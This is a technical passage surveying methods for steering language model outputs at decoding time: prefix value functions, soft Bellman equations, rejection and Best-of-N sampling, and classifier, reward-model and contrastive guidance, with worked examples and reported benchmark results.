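
V(x) = Σ p(v | x) V(xv).

For a complete text y, V(y) = φ(y). When the prefix is only the prompt, V equals Z. If V were available for every prefix, steering would require one lookup per candidate token and would match the target exactly.

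The same rule explains why squaring next-token probabilities failed to square the probabilities of finished texts. Dai and Du observe that the squared distribution is also a target of this form, with the base model's probability p(y) as the text weight. In the earlier example, this gives a prefix value of 0.45 for the first opening and 0.275 for the second. Multiplying by the base probabilities gives 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 and 0.55 × 0.275 ≈ 0.151, the same totals as squaring the probability of each finished text and summing the results for each opening.

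### Why the intermediate normalisers cancel

Every step of the exact rule divides by a normaliser, V(x), that depends on the prefix. One might expect these divisions to distort the distribution over finished texts, but they cancel. For a text of n tokens, write x₀ for the prompt and xₜ for the prefix after t tokens. The probability of the whole text is the product of the steps:

q(y) = p(y) × V(x₁)/V(x₀) × V(x₂)/V(x₁) × … × V(xₙ)/V(xₙ₋₁).

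Each value except the first and the last appears once above the line and once below it. What remains is p(y)V(xₙ)/V(x₀), which is p(y)φ(y)/Z.

The cancellation works because the recursion guarantees that the normaliser at each step equals the value the previous step multiplied by. Squaring next-token probabilities lacks this property. The normaliser is 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505 at the first step. At the second step, it is 1 after the first opening and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 after the second opening. The only error is that dividing by 0.5 doubles the probability of both texts that begin with the second opening, relative to the text that begins with the first.

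The blog post on soft value guidance calls the recursion a martingale condition. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, so V stays the same on average while the base model generates text.

### Solving the two-token example

Whether a text meets the goal depends on its second token. The base model ends the text in a with probability 0.1 after a first token a and 0.5 after b, so V(a) = 0.1 and V(b) = 0.5. The recursion gives Z = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26, which matches the direct sum.

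| First token | Base probability | Prefix value | Product | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.231 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.769 |

The steered process usually begins with b, although the goal doesn't constrain the first token and the base model prefers a, because texts that begin with b are five times as likely to end in a. At the second step, the finished text has weight 1 if the token is a and 0 if it is b, so the rule always chooses a. The four texts aa, ab, ba and bb have probabilities 0.231, 0, 0.769 and 0, exactly as the target requires.

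Under the target, each remaining text is 1/0.26 times as probable as under the base model. The target's KL divergence from the base model is therefore log(1/0.26), or about 1.35 nats. By the chain rule for KL divergence, 0.28 nats come from the first token and 1.06 from the second.

No method that always meets the goal can depart less from p than the target σ does. For any distribution q that contains only texts ending in a, KL(q ‖ p) equals log(1/Z) + KL(q ‖ σ), and the last term is zero only when q = σ. For example, choosing aa and ba with equal probability gives a KL(q ‖ p) of 1.52 nats.

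### The same recursion as a soft Bellman equation

Reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions that lead to high reward, has its own version of this recursion. The state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the reward arrives when the text is complete. A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. With φ(y) = exp(r(y)/β), define the soft value of a prefix as U(x) = β log V(x). Taking logarithms in the recursion gives

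U(x) = β log Σ p(v | x) exp( U(xv)/β ).

For a finished text, U(y) is the reward r(y). In an ordinary Bellman equation for the highest reachable reward, the right-hand side would be the largest U(xv). Here it is a soft maximum, which approaches that largest value as β approaches zero and approaches the plain average over the base model's next tokens as β grows. The exact token rule becomes

q(v | x) = p(v | x) exp( (U(xv) − U(x))/β ),

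so a token gains probability if it raises the soft value and loses probability if it lowers it.

With a reward of 1 for ending in a and β = 1, the soft values are 0.159 after a and 0.620 after b. At the prompt the soft value is 0.369, between the average reward of 0.26 and the maximum of 1. The rule gives b a first-token probability of 0.4 × exp(0.620 − 0.369) = 0.51. With departures penalized this strongly, steering raises that probability only from 0.40 to 0.51, whereas a strict condition raises it to 0.77.

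In general reinforcement learning problems, the same state can recur, so solving the soft Bellman equation usually requires repeated approximation. A text only grows, so no prefix occurs twice in it. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, point out that a single pass backwards from the finished texts therefore gives the exact solution. This pass is difficult because it has to visit so many prefixes.

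### Autoregressive and energy-based models

The target is an energy-based model, which gives each complete text y a score R(y), the negative of its "energy", and a probability proportional to exp(R(y)). For the target, R(y) = log p(y) + log φ(y). *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) had already compared energy-based models with autoregressive ones. Autoregressive models are easy to sample from because they normalise at every token. Energy-based models normalise only once, over all texts, so a goal for the whole text is easy to state but sampling is hard.

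Blondel and colleagues, in a paper revised in 2026, prove an exact correspondence between the two classes for texts of limited length. They write R(y) as a sum of per-token rewards r(x, v). This loses no generality, because the last token can carry the whole score. Let ℓ(x, v) be the logit of token v at prefix x, and let A(x) = log Σ exp(ℓ(x, u)) be the logarithm of the softmax normaliser there. Then the logits

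ℓ(x, v) = r(x, v) + A(xv)

define an autoregressive model with exactly the same distribution over finished texts. For the end token there is no later prefix, and the logit is just the reward. Running the equation in the other direction, r(x, v) = ℓ(x, v) − A(xv), recovers the rewards from the logits. The proof is again a cancellation. When we multiply the softmax probabilities of a text, each A(xv) added at one step disappears in the division at the next, and only the normaliser at the prompt remains.

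A token's logit is therefore its immediate reward plus the soft value of everything that can follow it. In the example with β = 1, the base model's log-probabilities serve as the per-token rewards, and the reward for ending in a is added at the last token. At the first step, the logit is log 0.6 + 0.159 = −0.352 for a and log 0.4 + 0.620 = −0.296 for b. Token b has the higher logit because its continuations have a higher soft value, since neither token earns the reward for ending in a at the first step.

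The result means that, with the right logits, drawing one token at a time produces the same texts as a model that scores whole texts. The autoregressive form therefore does not prevent planning ahead, contrary to a common objection to models trained to predict the next token. Blondel and colleagues show that the best possible next-token predictor for a set of examples already has these logits, without anyone computing the conversion.

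Very small models of both kinds were also trained on synthetic data, with so few possible texts that every normaliser could be computed exactly. Both kinds reached the same minimum loss, and the conversion formula turned the logits of one into those of the other.

The correspondence shows that equivalent token-level logits exist, but they may be hard to compute. Converting logits to rewards takes time proportional to the length of the text, while converting rewards to logits takes time exponential in the length, because A(xv) sums over all continuations. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalence assumes functions flexible enough to fit the data perfectly and ignores errors from training. An energy-based model scores the complete text, whereas an autoregressive model has to account for all possible continuations from the prefix alone. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention*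 (2023) repeats a caution from earlier work that an autoregressive model may need to be much larger or slower to imitate an energy-based one.

For imperfect logits, Blondel and colleagues bound the damage. Suppose every logit, at every prefix, lies within ε of its exact value, and texts have at most T tokens. Then

KL(q ‖ σ) ≤ 2Tε,

and the same bound holds with the two distributions swapped. To prove it, they show that an error of ε in the logits changes a softmax distribution by at most 2ε nats, and the chain rule for KL divergence adds this up over T tokens. With ε = 0.01 and 100 tokens, the bound is 2 nats. Their application is distillation, the training of an autoregressive model to imitate an energy-based one. But the proof uses only the logits, so it also covers a token rule that adds approximate values of log V to a fixed base model.

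The actual divergence can be far smaller than the bound. If we overstate log V(a) by 0.1 and understate log V(b) by 0.1 in the two-token example, the probability of a rises from 0.231 to 0.268. The divergence is 0.004 nats, and the bound for the step is 0.2. But ε is the largest error at any prefix, including prefixes that almost never occur, so a method that is accurate on typical text but far off on a few rare prefixes gets no useful guarantee. Blondel and colleagues cite a result that, for any desired ε, some transformer (the usual architecture of language models) achieves it, but the network's internal vectors must grow with the vocabulary.

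### One function under several names

Several fields arrived at the prefix value independently, and papers on steering use whichever name their field prefers.

| Name | Field | Relation to V |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal twist function | Sequential Monte Carlo | V, up to a constant for each prefix length |
| Doob's h-function | Theory of random processes | V |
| Survival probability | Decoding with a grammar | V when text weights are 0 or 1 |
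| Soft value function | Reinforcement learning | log V or β log V |

Zhao and colleagues use a twist function to reweight partial texts in sequential Monte Carlo, a sampling method that extends many partial texts in parallel. The optimal twist function gives each partial text the same probability it has under the target, which is the property σ(x) = p(x)V(x)/Z derived above. Multiplying all values at one length by the same constant has no effect, because the constant cancels when the rule rescales.

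Doob's h-transform comes from Joseph Doob's 1957 paper on random motion conditioned on where it ends up. It multiplies the probability of each move by h(next state)/h(current state), where h is the probability of reaching the desired end. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states the transform for language models and proves it in one line from Bayes' rule. Given that the finished text meets a condition, the probability that the next token is v equals the model's original probability of v, times the probability of meeting the condition after v, divided by the probability of meeting it before v. This is the exact token rule with V as the probability of meeting the condition.

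### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling samples from the target exactly without knowing V. It draws a complete text y from the base model, accepts it with probability φ(y)/M, where M is the largest text weight, and starts again if the text is rejected. The chance of drawing y and then accepting it is p(y)φ(y)/M, which is proportional to σ(y), so accepted texts follow the target. This procedure implements the imaginary judge of the Bayesian reading. Korbak and colleagues describe it as the simplest decoding-time way to simulate the posterior.

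It works on whole texts and leaves every next-token distribution unchanged, so it is not steering in the sense defined earlier. However, it sets a standard of exactness for judging token rules. It also works with any service that returns text, even one that doesn't provide token probabilities.

The average number of draws depends on how often the base model already produces what the user wants. Each draw is accepted with probability Z/M, so the average is M/Z. For a strict condition, where the weights are 0 or 1, this is 1/Z, or about 3.8 draws in the two-token example. With the 0/1 reward and β = 1, it falls to 1.9, because texts that miss the goal are still sometimes accepted. For a strict condition, the average also equals the exponential of the KL divergence between the target and the base model. The example's divergence of 1.35 nats gives 3.8 draws, and 10 nats would give about 22,000.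 If one text in a million meets the condition, the method generates a million complete texts on average for each one it returns.

Best-of-N sampling avoids this open-ended computation by fixing the number of draws, but it no longer meets the original goal exactly. With four draws in the two-token example, there is a 30% chance that none ends in *a*.

Dai and Du show that Best-of-N samples exactly from a different target when no two texts have the same reward. This target weights each text y by F(y)ᴺ⁻¹, where F(y) is the share of the base model's outputs whose reward is no higher than y's. With N = 4, a text of median reward has a weight of 0.5³ = 0.125, compared with 1 for the best possible text. Only the ranking of the rewards matters, so multiplying every reward by ten has no effect. The divergence from the base model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 4.5 nats for N = 256, however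 long the texts are.

Much of the waste in rejection sampling comes from finishing texts that went wrong near the beginning. Rohatgi and colleagues compare it with a sampler that uses V to accept or reject each token as it is drawn. Suppose a base model chooses uniformly among three tokens a, b and c, and the goal is a text without c. For 100 tokens, Z is (2/3)¹⁰⁰, so whole-text rejection needs about 4 × 10¹⁷ complete texts on average. The prefix value V is the same after a as after b and zero after c, so the token-level sampler rejects only c. It needs an average of 1.5 draws per token, or 150 single-token draws in total. V has a simple formula here, but for most real goals it is intractable to compute, so practical methods have to learn or estimate it.

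## Classifiers and value functions as guidance

A trained network usually estimates the prefix value V. The methods differ in what the network predicts, which texts it is trained on, and how often it must run per token.

### Classifier guidance from Bayes' rule

Suppose the goal is a polite text. Write P(polite | x) for the probability that a text turns out polite if it begins with x and the base model writes the rest. Bayes' rule gives the next-token distribution conditional on politeness:

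p(v | x, polite) = p(v | x) P(polite | xv) / P(polite | x).

*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) expresses P(polite | x) as the average of a classifier's output φ(y) on the finished text y, taken over the base model's completions of x. This average is the prefix value V(x), so classifier guidance is the exact token rule, provided that the classifier predicts the finished text's average score from the prefix.

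An ordinary classifier instead scores the words it receives as if they were the whole text. In the two-token example, the goal is a text that ends in a. A classifier of finished texts, applied to the one-token prefixes, gives 1 to a and 0 to b, because the string "a" does end in a. Steering with these scores always starts with a and, if the second step is correct, always produces aa, which has a probability of only 23% under the target. The correct forecasts rank the prefixes in the opposite order, with 0.1 for a and 0.5 for b.

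### PPLM, GeDi and FUDGE

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, used the classifier's gradient to adjust the keys and values, the vectors that a transformer stores for earlier tokens and uses to predict the next one. Before generating each token, their method, PPLM, computes the log-probability of the desired attribute and moves the stored vectors a small step in the direction that increases it. After three to ten steps, PPLM runs the model again to get the new next-token distribution.

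Without a constraint, these steps soon produce unnatural text that the classifier still scores highly, so PPLM penalizes the KL divergence between the modified and unmodified next-token distributions. It also samples from a weighted geometric mean of the two, with a weight of 0.8 to 0.95 on the modified one. To guide a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters, the attribute model can be just a list of words or a single layer with about 1,000 parameters per attribute. Most of the compute goes to repeated forward and backward passes through the language model, which also require access to its internals. PPLM uses the gradient to find a small change that would help, but it never computes a prefix value for each candidate token, so its output is not guaranteed to follow the target distribution.

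Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, found a way to score every candidate token at once. They used a small language model that takes a label, such as "positive" or "negative", as part of its input. If both labels are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

P(positive | xv) = p₊(xv) / (p₊(xv) + p₋(xv)),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the small model gives to the whole prefix under each label. The program already has these probabilities for x, so each step takes just one next-token prediction per label. Suppose x is equally probable under both. If "wonderful" then has probability 0.03 under the positive label and 0.01 under the negative one, it scores 0.75. If "cinematic" has 0.02 under both, it scores 0.5. A guide trained on film reviews therefore doesn't push the base model towards writing about films. In a test with prompts from books, the guided model produced book-like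 text with the intended tone, whereas the guide on its own wrote film reviews.

GeDi addresses the forecasting problem because the probability an autoregressive model gives a prefix already sums over all completions. But the forecast covers texts like the guide's training data rather than texts the base model would write. In practice, GeDi also departs from Bayes' rule by dividing the log-probabilities by the prefix length, raising the resulting class probability to a power above one, and removing low-scoring tokens.

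*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trained a classifier directly on prefixes. Each prefix gets the label of the finished text, even if the prefix doesn't reveal it yet. Individual labels are noisy, but the prediction with the lowest average squared error or log loss is the share of positive labels among texts that begin with the prefix. In the two-token example, one in ten base-model texts that begin with a also ends in a, so the classifier learns 0.1, which is V(a). If the training texts came from elsewhere and half of those beginning with a ended in a, it would learn 0.5 for both prefixes and leave the first token's probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4.

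FUDGE requires only the base model's logits. Yang and Klein reported gains on three tasks: completing couplets, keeping to a topic, and making translations more formal. The drawback is that a classifier that returns one score per text has to run separately for each candidate token. For vocabularies of more than 20,000 tokens, Krause and colleagues put GeDi's saving over such a classifier at around 10,000-fold. They also timed PPLM and GeDi on GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters:

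| Method | Work for each token | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | One pass of the base model | 0.060 |
| GeDi | One base pass and two passes of a 345-million-parameter guide | 0.095 |
| PPLM | Ten updates, each with a forward and a backward pass | 3.116 |
| FUDGE | One base pass and a classifier score for each candidate | – |

### Controlled decoding

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, extended prefix classifiers to rewards of any kind. Let m(x) be the mean reward of the base model's completions of x. At each step, they look for the next-token distribution q that maximises

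λ ( Σ q(v) m(xv) − m(x) ) − KL(q ‖ p).

This is the trade-off behind the general rule, with m(xv) as the score, so the solution is q(v | x) ∝ p(v | x) exp(λ m(xv)).

A network called the prefix scorer estimates m. Mudgal and colleagues train it in two ways. CD-FUDGE samples complete responses from the base model and fits the score of every prefix to the final reward, much as FUDGE does with labels. CD-Q uses the recursion m(x) = Σ p(v | x) m(xv). It fits the score of each prefix to the average of the scorer's current predictions one token later, and uses the actual reward only at the end of the text. CD-Q can therefore learn from texts that the base model did not write, although it still needs the base model's next-token probabilities.

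The tokenwise version of controlled decoding applies the formula above. The blockwise version draws K continuations of M tokens from the base model, keeps the one with the highest prefix score, and repeats. This is best-of-K sampling on short stretches of text, so it is not a token rule in the sense used here. A user waits for M tokens instead of the full response that ordinary best-of-K requires.

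The experiments used a small PaLM 2 model as the base model and a fine-tuned version of it as the prefix scorer. The first reward was the logarithm of the response length. Blockwise CD-Q with K = 6 reached about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. Both tokenwise versions had a better trade-off between length and KL divergence than models fine-tuned for length. Blockwise CD-FUDGE did worse than blockwise CD-Q, probably because its length predictions were much noisier.

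Some of these divergences are upper bounds rather than measurements. For best-of-K, Mudgal and colleagues used the bound log K − (K − 1)/K, and for the blockwise version they multiplied it by the number of blocks. The bound is 2.93 nats for K = 50 and 0.96 nats per block for K = 6, so three blocks at K = 6 have about the same bound as one round of best-of-50. Any error from using upper bounds favors the fine-tuned models over the sampling methods.

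Results were weaker when the reward was a model of human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. A larger model compared each method's answers with the base model's. Tokenwise control gave little improvement over the other methods. Both blockwise versions gave a substantial improvement, but neither matched best-of-K. Shorter blocks generally made the trade-off worse. The weaker results may be partly due to the scorers. Given two finished responses, they picked the one people preferred in 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied their training signal.

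The CD-Q scorer also performed about as well as best-of-K on larger PaLM 2 models without retraining. This transfer is useful in practice, although m is defined for one particular base model.

### Mean reward and soft value

Controlled decoding solves a separate optimization problem at each token, so its solution differs from the exact rule for maximizing the expected reward of the finished text minus β times the KL divergence in nats. With λ = 1/β, the exact rule multiplies p(v | x) by the mean of exp(r/β) over completions, whereas controlled decoding multiplies it by the exponential of the mean of r/β. By Jensen's inequality, the exact rule's factor is at least as large as controlled decoding's, and the two are equal only if all completions have the same reward.

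Suppose β = 0.1 and two candidate tokens have equal base probability. Completions after the first token earn 0 or 1 with equal probability, while every completion after the second earns 0.6. The soft value β log V is 0.1 × log( (1 + exp(10))/2 ) = 0.93 for the first token and 0.6 for the second.

| Completions earn | Mean reward | Soft value | Probability, controlled decoding | Probability, exact rule |
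|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, equal chance | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| Always 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.04 |

The exact rule favors the gamble because steering continues after this token, and later steps can turn an even chance of earning 1 into near certainty. This adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, of divergence. At β = 0.1, the resulting penalty subtracts 0.07 from the reward of 1, leaving 0.93. The mean reward is the expected reward if steering stopped after the current token. When divergence is penalized more heavily, the two rules can agree. At β = 2, the soft value of the gamble is 0.56, so both rules favor the sure 0.6.

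For a yes-or-no property, the mean reward is the probability of the property, so it equals V. FUDGE multiplies by this probability, which is exact, while controlled decoding multiplies by the exponential of λ times the probability, which is not. In the two-token example, λ = 4.02 gives the first token exactly the right probabilities, but about 5% of the finished texts still end in b.

Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation is more restrictive than one for whole texts, but they evaluate it on the reward and divergence of whole texts. This favours methods that directly optimise the trade-off between the two.

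### Reward models trained on finished texts

Instead of training a prefix scorer, one can feed prefixes to an existing reward model. A method called ARGS does this. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, argue that the resulting scores have no sound basis. Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers y to y′ is

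1 / (1 + exp( r(y′) − r(y) )),

and training adjusts r to make the recorded choices probable. Every term of this loss concerns finished responses. The loss is therefore the same whatever r gives to prefixes, and Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model with the lowest possible loss may give them any values at all. In their extreme case, r is zero for every prefix and correct for every finished text. Steering with it leaves the base model's distribution unchanged until the last token, when it is too late to help.

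The theorem shows only what training permits, so a network trained on finished texts may still give sensible scores to prefixes that resemble them. In the same paper, ARGS raised the average reward of summaries from −0.11 to 1.57, which arbitrary scores would be very unlikely to do.

The proposed remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on prefixes. If one response was preferred to another, PARGS treats its first i tokens as preferred to the other's first i tokens, for every length i. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the difference between two prefix scores then determines the average probability, over responses in the preference data, that a response beginning with the first prefix is preferred to one beginning with the second.

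Sampling with these scores does not follow the target for finished texts. For each length i, the scores define a separate target over prefixes,

σᵢ(x) ∝ p(x) exp(λ r(x)),

and Rashid and colleagues prove that the PARGS token rule is proportional to the ratio σᵢ(xv)/σᵢ₋₁(x). The exact rule is also a ratio of this kind, but there both terms come from a single distribution over finished texts, so the normalisers cancel along the text. For PARGS they would cancel only if exp(λ r(x)) obeyed the recursion for V, and nothing in the training enforces this. Rashid and colleagues accept the mismatch as the price of a method that runs in linear time, because the exact ratio requires sums over exponentially many completions.

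On summaries written by GPT2-large and scored by a separate reward model, PARGS reached an average reward of 2.36, compared with 0.32 for controlled decoding, 2.2 for best-of-10 and 2.41 for a model fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. The evidence for PARGS is much weaker on dialogue with Llama-2-7B, where it scored −0.88, compared with −0.97 for ARGS and −1.08 for controlled decoding. Neither gap clearly exceeds the standard errors, which are about 0.2, and best-of-10 scored higher than all three, at 0.17.

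PARGS scores the ten most probable tokens at each step, which takes ten passes of the reward model. By the paper's estimate, this adds 4.3 times the base model's computation for GPT2-large and 0.47 times for Llama-2-7B, which is about 20 times the size of the reward model.

### Scoring all next tokens in one call

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed these repeated passes. Its reward model, FaRMA, has the same architecture as a language model. It reads the prefix once and returns, for every token in the vocabulary, the score of the prefix extended by that token.

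They also changed what the scores mean, after finding faults in both earlier methods. PARGS's scores depend on which responses happen to be in the preference data. Suppose the best response shares its opening with two poor ones, and a mediocre response opens differently. If the data compare the mediocre response with each of the other three, the shared opening wins only one comparison out of three, so PARGS gives it a lower score than the mediocre response's opening.

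Their objection to controlled decoding resembles the example in the table above. One prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The mean rewards are 0 and 4, so controlled decoding favors the second prefix, which can never lead to the best response.

FaRMA instead scores a prefix by the highest reward that any completion could earn. Training alternates between Bradley–Terry comparisons of finished responses and a second loss,

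½ ( s(x) − max s(xv) )²,

where s is the score and the maximum runs over all next tokens v. One pass yields all the candidates' scores, so the maximum is cheap to compute. With perfect training, no prefix scores higher than one that leads to the best response.

This guarantee suits a user who wants the highest reward, however improbable the completion that earns it. The highest reachable reward is the limit of the soft value as β approaches zero. If the reward of 6 had a one-in-a-million chance and every other completion earned −6, FaRMA would still score the prefix 6, but its soft value at β = 1 would be −5.8, far below the sure 4. The target penalizes leaving the base model, so V depends on that model by definition, although Rashid and colleagues argue that a score shouldn't, since the base model is what we want to improve.

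These results are for 100 summaries with Llama-3.2-1B. CARDS is based on rejection sampling, and DPO fine-tunes the weights on the preference data.

| Method | Average reward | Standard error | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.98 | 0.18 | 2 |
| Controlled decoding | 1.15 | 0.16 | 29 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 0.16 | 32 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 0.19 | 31 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 0.16 | 17 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 0.15 | 5 |
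| DPO | 2.08 | 0.18 | 2 |

FaRMA is clearly faster, with about 53 reward model calls per summary compared with about 584 for PARGS. The gain in reward is less certain because the dialogue scores, 1.80 for FaRMA, 1.63 for PARGS and 1.92 for CARDS, were all within about one standard error of each other. The same architecture, a network with one output per token, could learn the mean reward or the soft value just as well as the maximum.

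### Simulating the future cheaply

Another option is to keep the classifier of finished texts unchanged and give it a finished text. Sampling many completions for every candidate token would give a good estimate of V but take far too long, so SConE, a method by Ahmed and colleagues, uses one rough completion per candidate. It takes the most probable next tokens and has ModernBERT, a small model that fills in blanks, write a continuation s for each.

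A single sample says little about a rare property, because the classifier will usually return a value near zero. SConE therefore also uses the classifier's gradient at s to estimate its output for similar texts:

V(xv) ≈ φ(s) + ∇φ(s) · (ē − e(s)).

Here e(s) is the average of the token embeddings of s, and ē is the expected value of this average over texts close to s. To make ē easy to compute, SConE conditions the token probabilities at each position on the other tokens of s and treats the positions as independent. The estimate needs no training, but the linear formula is reliable only near s, and the true completions may not be close to s.

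Ahmed and colleagues tested SConE on Llama-3.2-1B with 400 prompts, sampling ten continuations of up to 25 tokens per prompt. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation was 37.25% without steering, 2.75% with best-of-N and 0.25% with SConE. Both methods reduced fluency by about the same amount. When steering towards toxicity, a goal the base model rarely meets, SConE reached 93.75% and best-of-N 62.5%, but SConE's texts were much less fluent. The classifier that guided the sampling also scored the results, so some of SConE's advantage may come from exploiting the classifier's mistakes.

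### Steering only some tokens

The methods so far intervene at every token. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) applies the controlled-decoding rule only where the base model is uncertain. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token distribution, −Σ p(v) log p(v), and leaves the distribution unchanged when the entropy is below a threshold. The best threshold was usually around 1.0, roughly the entropy of a choice among three equally likely tokens.

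They also tried steering random tokens, the first tokens of the response, and tokens chosen by how far back the model's attention reaches. Choosing tokens by entropy worked best overall. Steering the first tokens did well on safety prompts when only a few tokens were steered, but it fell behind on general instructions.

Nearly all the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models tested did best when between 20% and 80% of tokens were steered. In most settings, steering about 20% matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation. Steering every token often gave lower rewards, especially at high guidance strength. If the prefix values were exact, there would be no need to skip any tokens, so this decline suggests errors in the value model. Hu and colleagues also give this as part of their explanation.

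The exact rule helps explain why skipping confident predictions is usually harmless. Suppose the base model gives one token a probability of 0.99, and the only alternative has a prefix value of 1. If the likely token's prefix value is 0.5, the exact rule lowers its probability only to 0.98. If that value is 0.001, the probability falls to 0.09. An entropy threshold would miss this second case, where the base model strongly favors a token that will probably lead to a bad outcome. Hu and colleagues list such low-entropy tokens among the limitations.

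Their value model is trained with a new loss that fits the average score over all prefixes of a response to the final reward, rather than fitting each prefix's score. Steering every token with this model raised the reward of Qwen3-1.7B on safety prompts from 12.99 to 16.25. ARGS scored −3.51 on the same prompts and −9.57 on general instructions, where the unsteered model scored 1.81. However, the new loss leaves the individual scores undetermined, so the case for it is empirical. Scores of zero everywhere except at the last token could satisfy it perfectly, which is the same weakness that Rashid and colleagues found in reward models for finished texts.

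*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov et al., 2026) presents a rule for deciding at each token whether to intervene. The rule forbids any token whose prefix value, here the probability of a safe response, is below a threshold c, and rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens without changing their ratios.

This makes it possible to limit unnecessary interventions, meaning those on responses that would have been safe anyway. Among safe responses, the next token follows the exact rule, so the average of 1/V(xv) is Σ p(v | x) V(xv)/V(x) × 1/V(xv) = 1/V(x). The quantity (1 − V)/V is therefore a martingale, and Ville's inequality limits how often a non-negative martingale rises far above its starting value. If the base model answers a prompt safely with probability Z, the share of safe responses in which the value ever falls below c is at most

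(1 − Z)/Z × c/(1 − c).

For Z = 0.9 and c = 0.5, that is 11%. The bound can be loose. In the two-token example with c = 0.2, the filter blocks a as the first token, so it always produces ba. This removes aa, which makes up 23% of the texts that meet the goal, while the bound is 71%. The result also differs from the target, which keeps aa.

The bound assumes exact values. When the values are estimated, Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using a separate sample of safe responses. The measured rate of unnecessary interventions closely followed the chosen level. On two data sets of safety prompts, and at similar levels of safety, the filtered responses were closer to the base model's responses than those produced by controlled decoding, ARGS or CARDS.

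The filter also gave safer responses than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 settings when random noise was added to the value estimates. But controlled decoding was barely steering in this test, because it ran at λ = 0.2, which by the paper's formula changes the odds between two tokens by at most 22%.

### Giving the classifier enough margin

A classifier's signal can also be too weak to change the outcome. *Margin-calibrated Classifier Guidance for Property-driven Synthesis Planning* (Laabid and Garg, 2026) reports this problem in chemistry. The base model writes molecules as strings of characters and proposes ingredients for making a given product, while the classifier steers it towards a particular type of reaction. If the base model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.9 and the token needed for that reaction 0.05, the classifier must rate the needed token more than 18 times as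 highly to put it ahead at guidance strength 1.

Bayes' rule would give the right ratio if the probabilities were exact, but the ratio is hard to estimate from data. Laabid and Garg analyse a prefix at which the desired reaction type is rare and seldom continues with the base model's most likely token. The estimate depends mainly on how many training examples have both that reaction type and that token, and in their simulation it needs about ten per prefix. If the reaction type accounts for 5% of examples and 5% of those continue with the token, getting ten requires 4,000 examples of a single prefix, far more than chemical data sets contain.

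Laabid and Garg create the missing contrast during training by replacing the last token of a partial string with a random one and labelling the result as belonging to no reaction type. They then add a penalty unless the correct token's combined score, log p plus the classifier's log-probability, exceeds that of the base model's most probable alternative by a fixed margin. A classifier trained this way no longer estimates P(property | xv), so the steered distribution is not the Bayesian posterior. This matters little for their purposes, because they search for high-scoring strings and don't draw samples.

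On 190 target molecules, the share with at least one complete synthesis route rose from 16.8% without guidance to 78.4% with guidance on the reaction type, and to 95.3% with guidance towards a given starting material. The reaction types and starting materials came from known routes, to simulate a chemist who already has a plan. With a base model trained on different data, the unguided share was already 81%, and both kinds of guidance raised it to 91%. With that model, however, guidance on the reaction type reduced the share of proposed reactions that a second model predicted would yield the intended product from 26% to 5%.

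## Guidance from the difference between two predictions

The score in a token rule doesn't have to come from a trained classifier or value network. It can also come from comparing two next-token distributions, produced by two language models or by one model with two prompts. If p₊ is the distribution closer to what the user wants and p₋ is the one further from it, the steered distribution is

q(v) ∝ p(v) ( p₊(v) / p₋(v) )^α.

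All three distributions depend on the current prefix. This method applies the general rule with log p₊(v) − log p₋(v) as the score and α as the guidance strength. If a token is twice as probable under p₊ as under p₋, its weight doubles at α = 1 and quadruples at α = 2. In logits, the rule is z + α(z₊ − z₋).

### Which predictions each method compares

In *DExperts*, Liu et al. (2021) steered a GPT-2 model away from toxic language with two other copies of GPT-2. They fine-tuned the "anti-expert" on online comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the "expert" on comments that no annotator had. Both copies learn the style of online comments, so the style largely cancels in the ratio of their probabilities, leaving mostly the difference in toxicity.

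*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) compares a large model with a small one, such as OPT-13B with OPT-125M. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more often, so a token that is much more probable under the large model than under the small one is less likely to be one of these mistakes. There is no third model, so the score is just the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, which is the common form with p equal for all permitted tokens. A beam search, which extends several partial texts in parallel and keeps the best, then looks for a text with a high total score, so the result isn't a sample from q.

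Classifier-free guidance began in image generation, and Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it to text. It runs the same model with and without the prompt c. Let x stand for the tokens generated so far, without the prompt. The token rule is

q(v | x) ∝ p(v | x, c)^γ p(v | x)^(1−γ).

At γ = 0 the prompt has no effect, γ = 1 is ordinary prompting, and larger values amplify the prompt's effect. Some papers start from the prompted model and call γ − 1 the strength. A prediction made with a "negative prompt" can replace the unprompted one, and the rule then pushes away from text written under that prompt.

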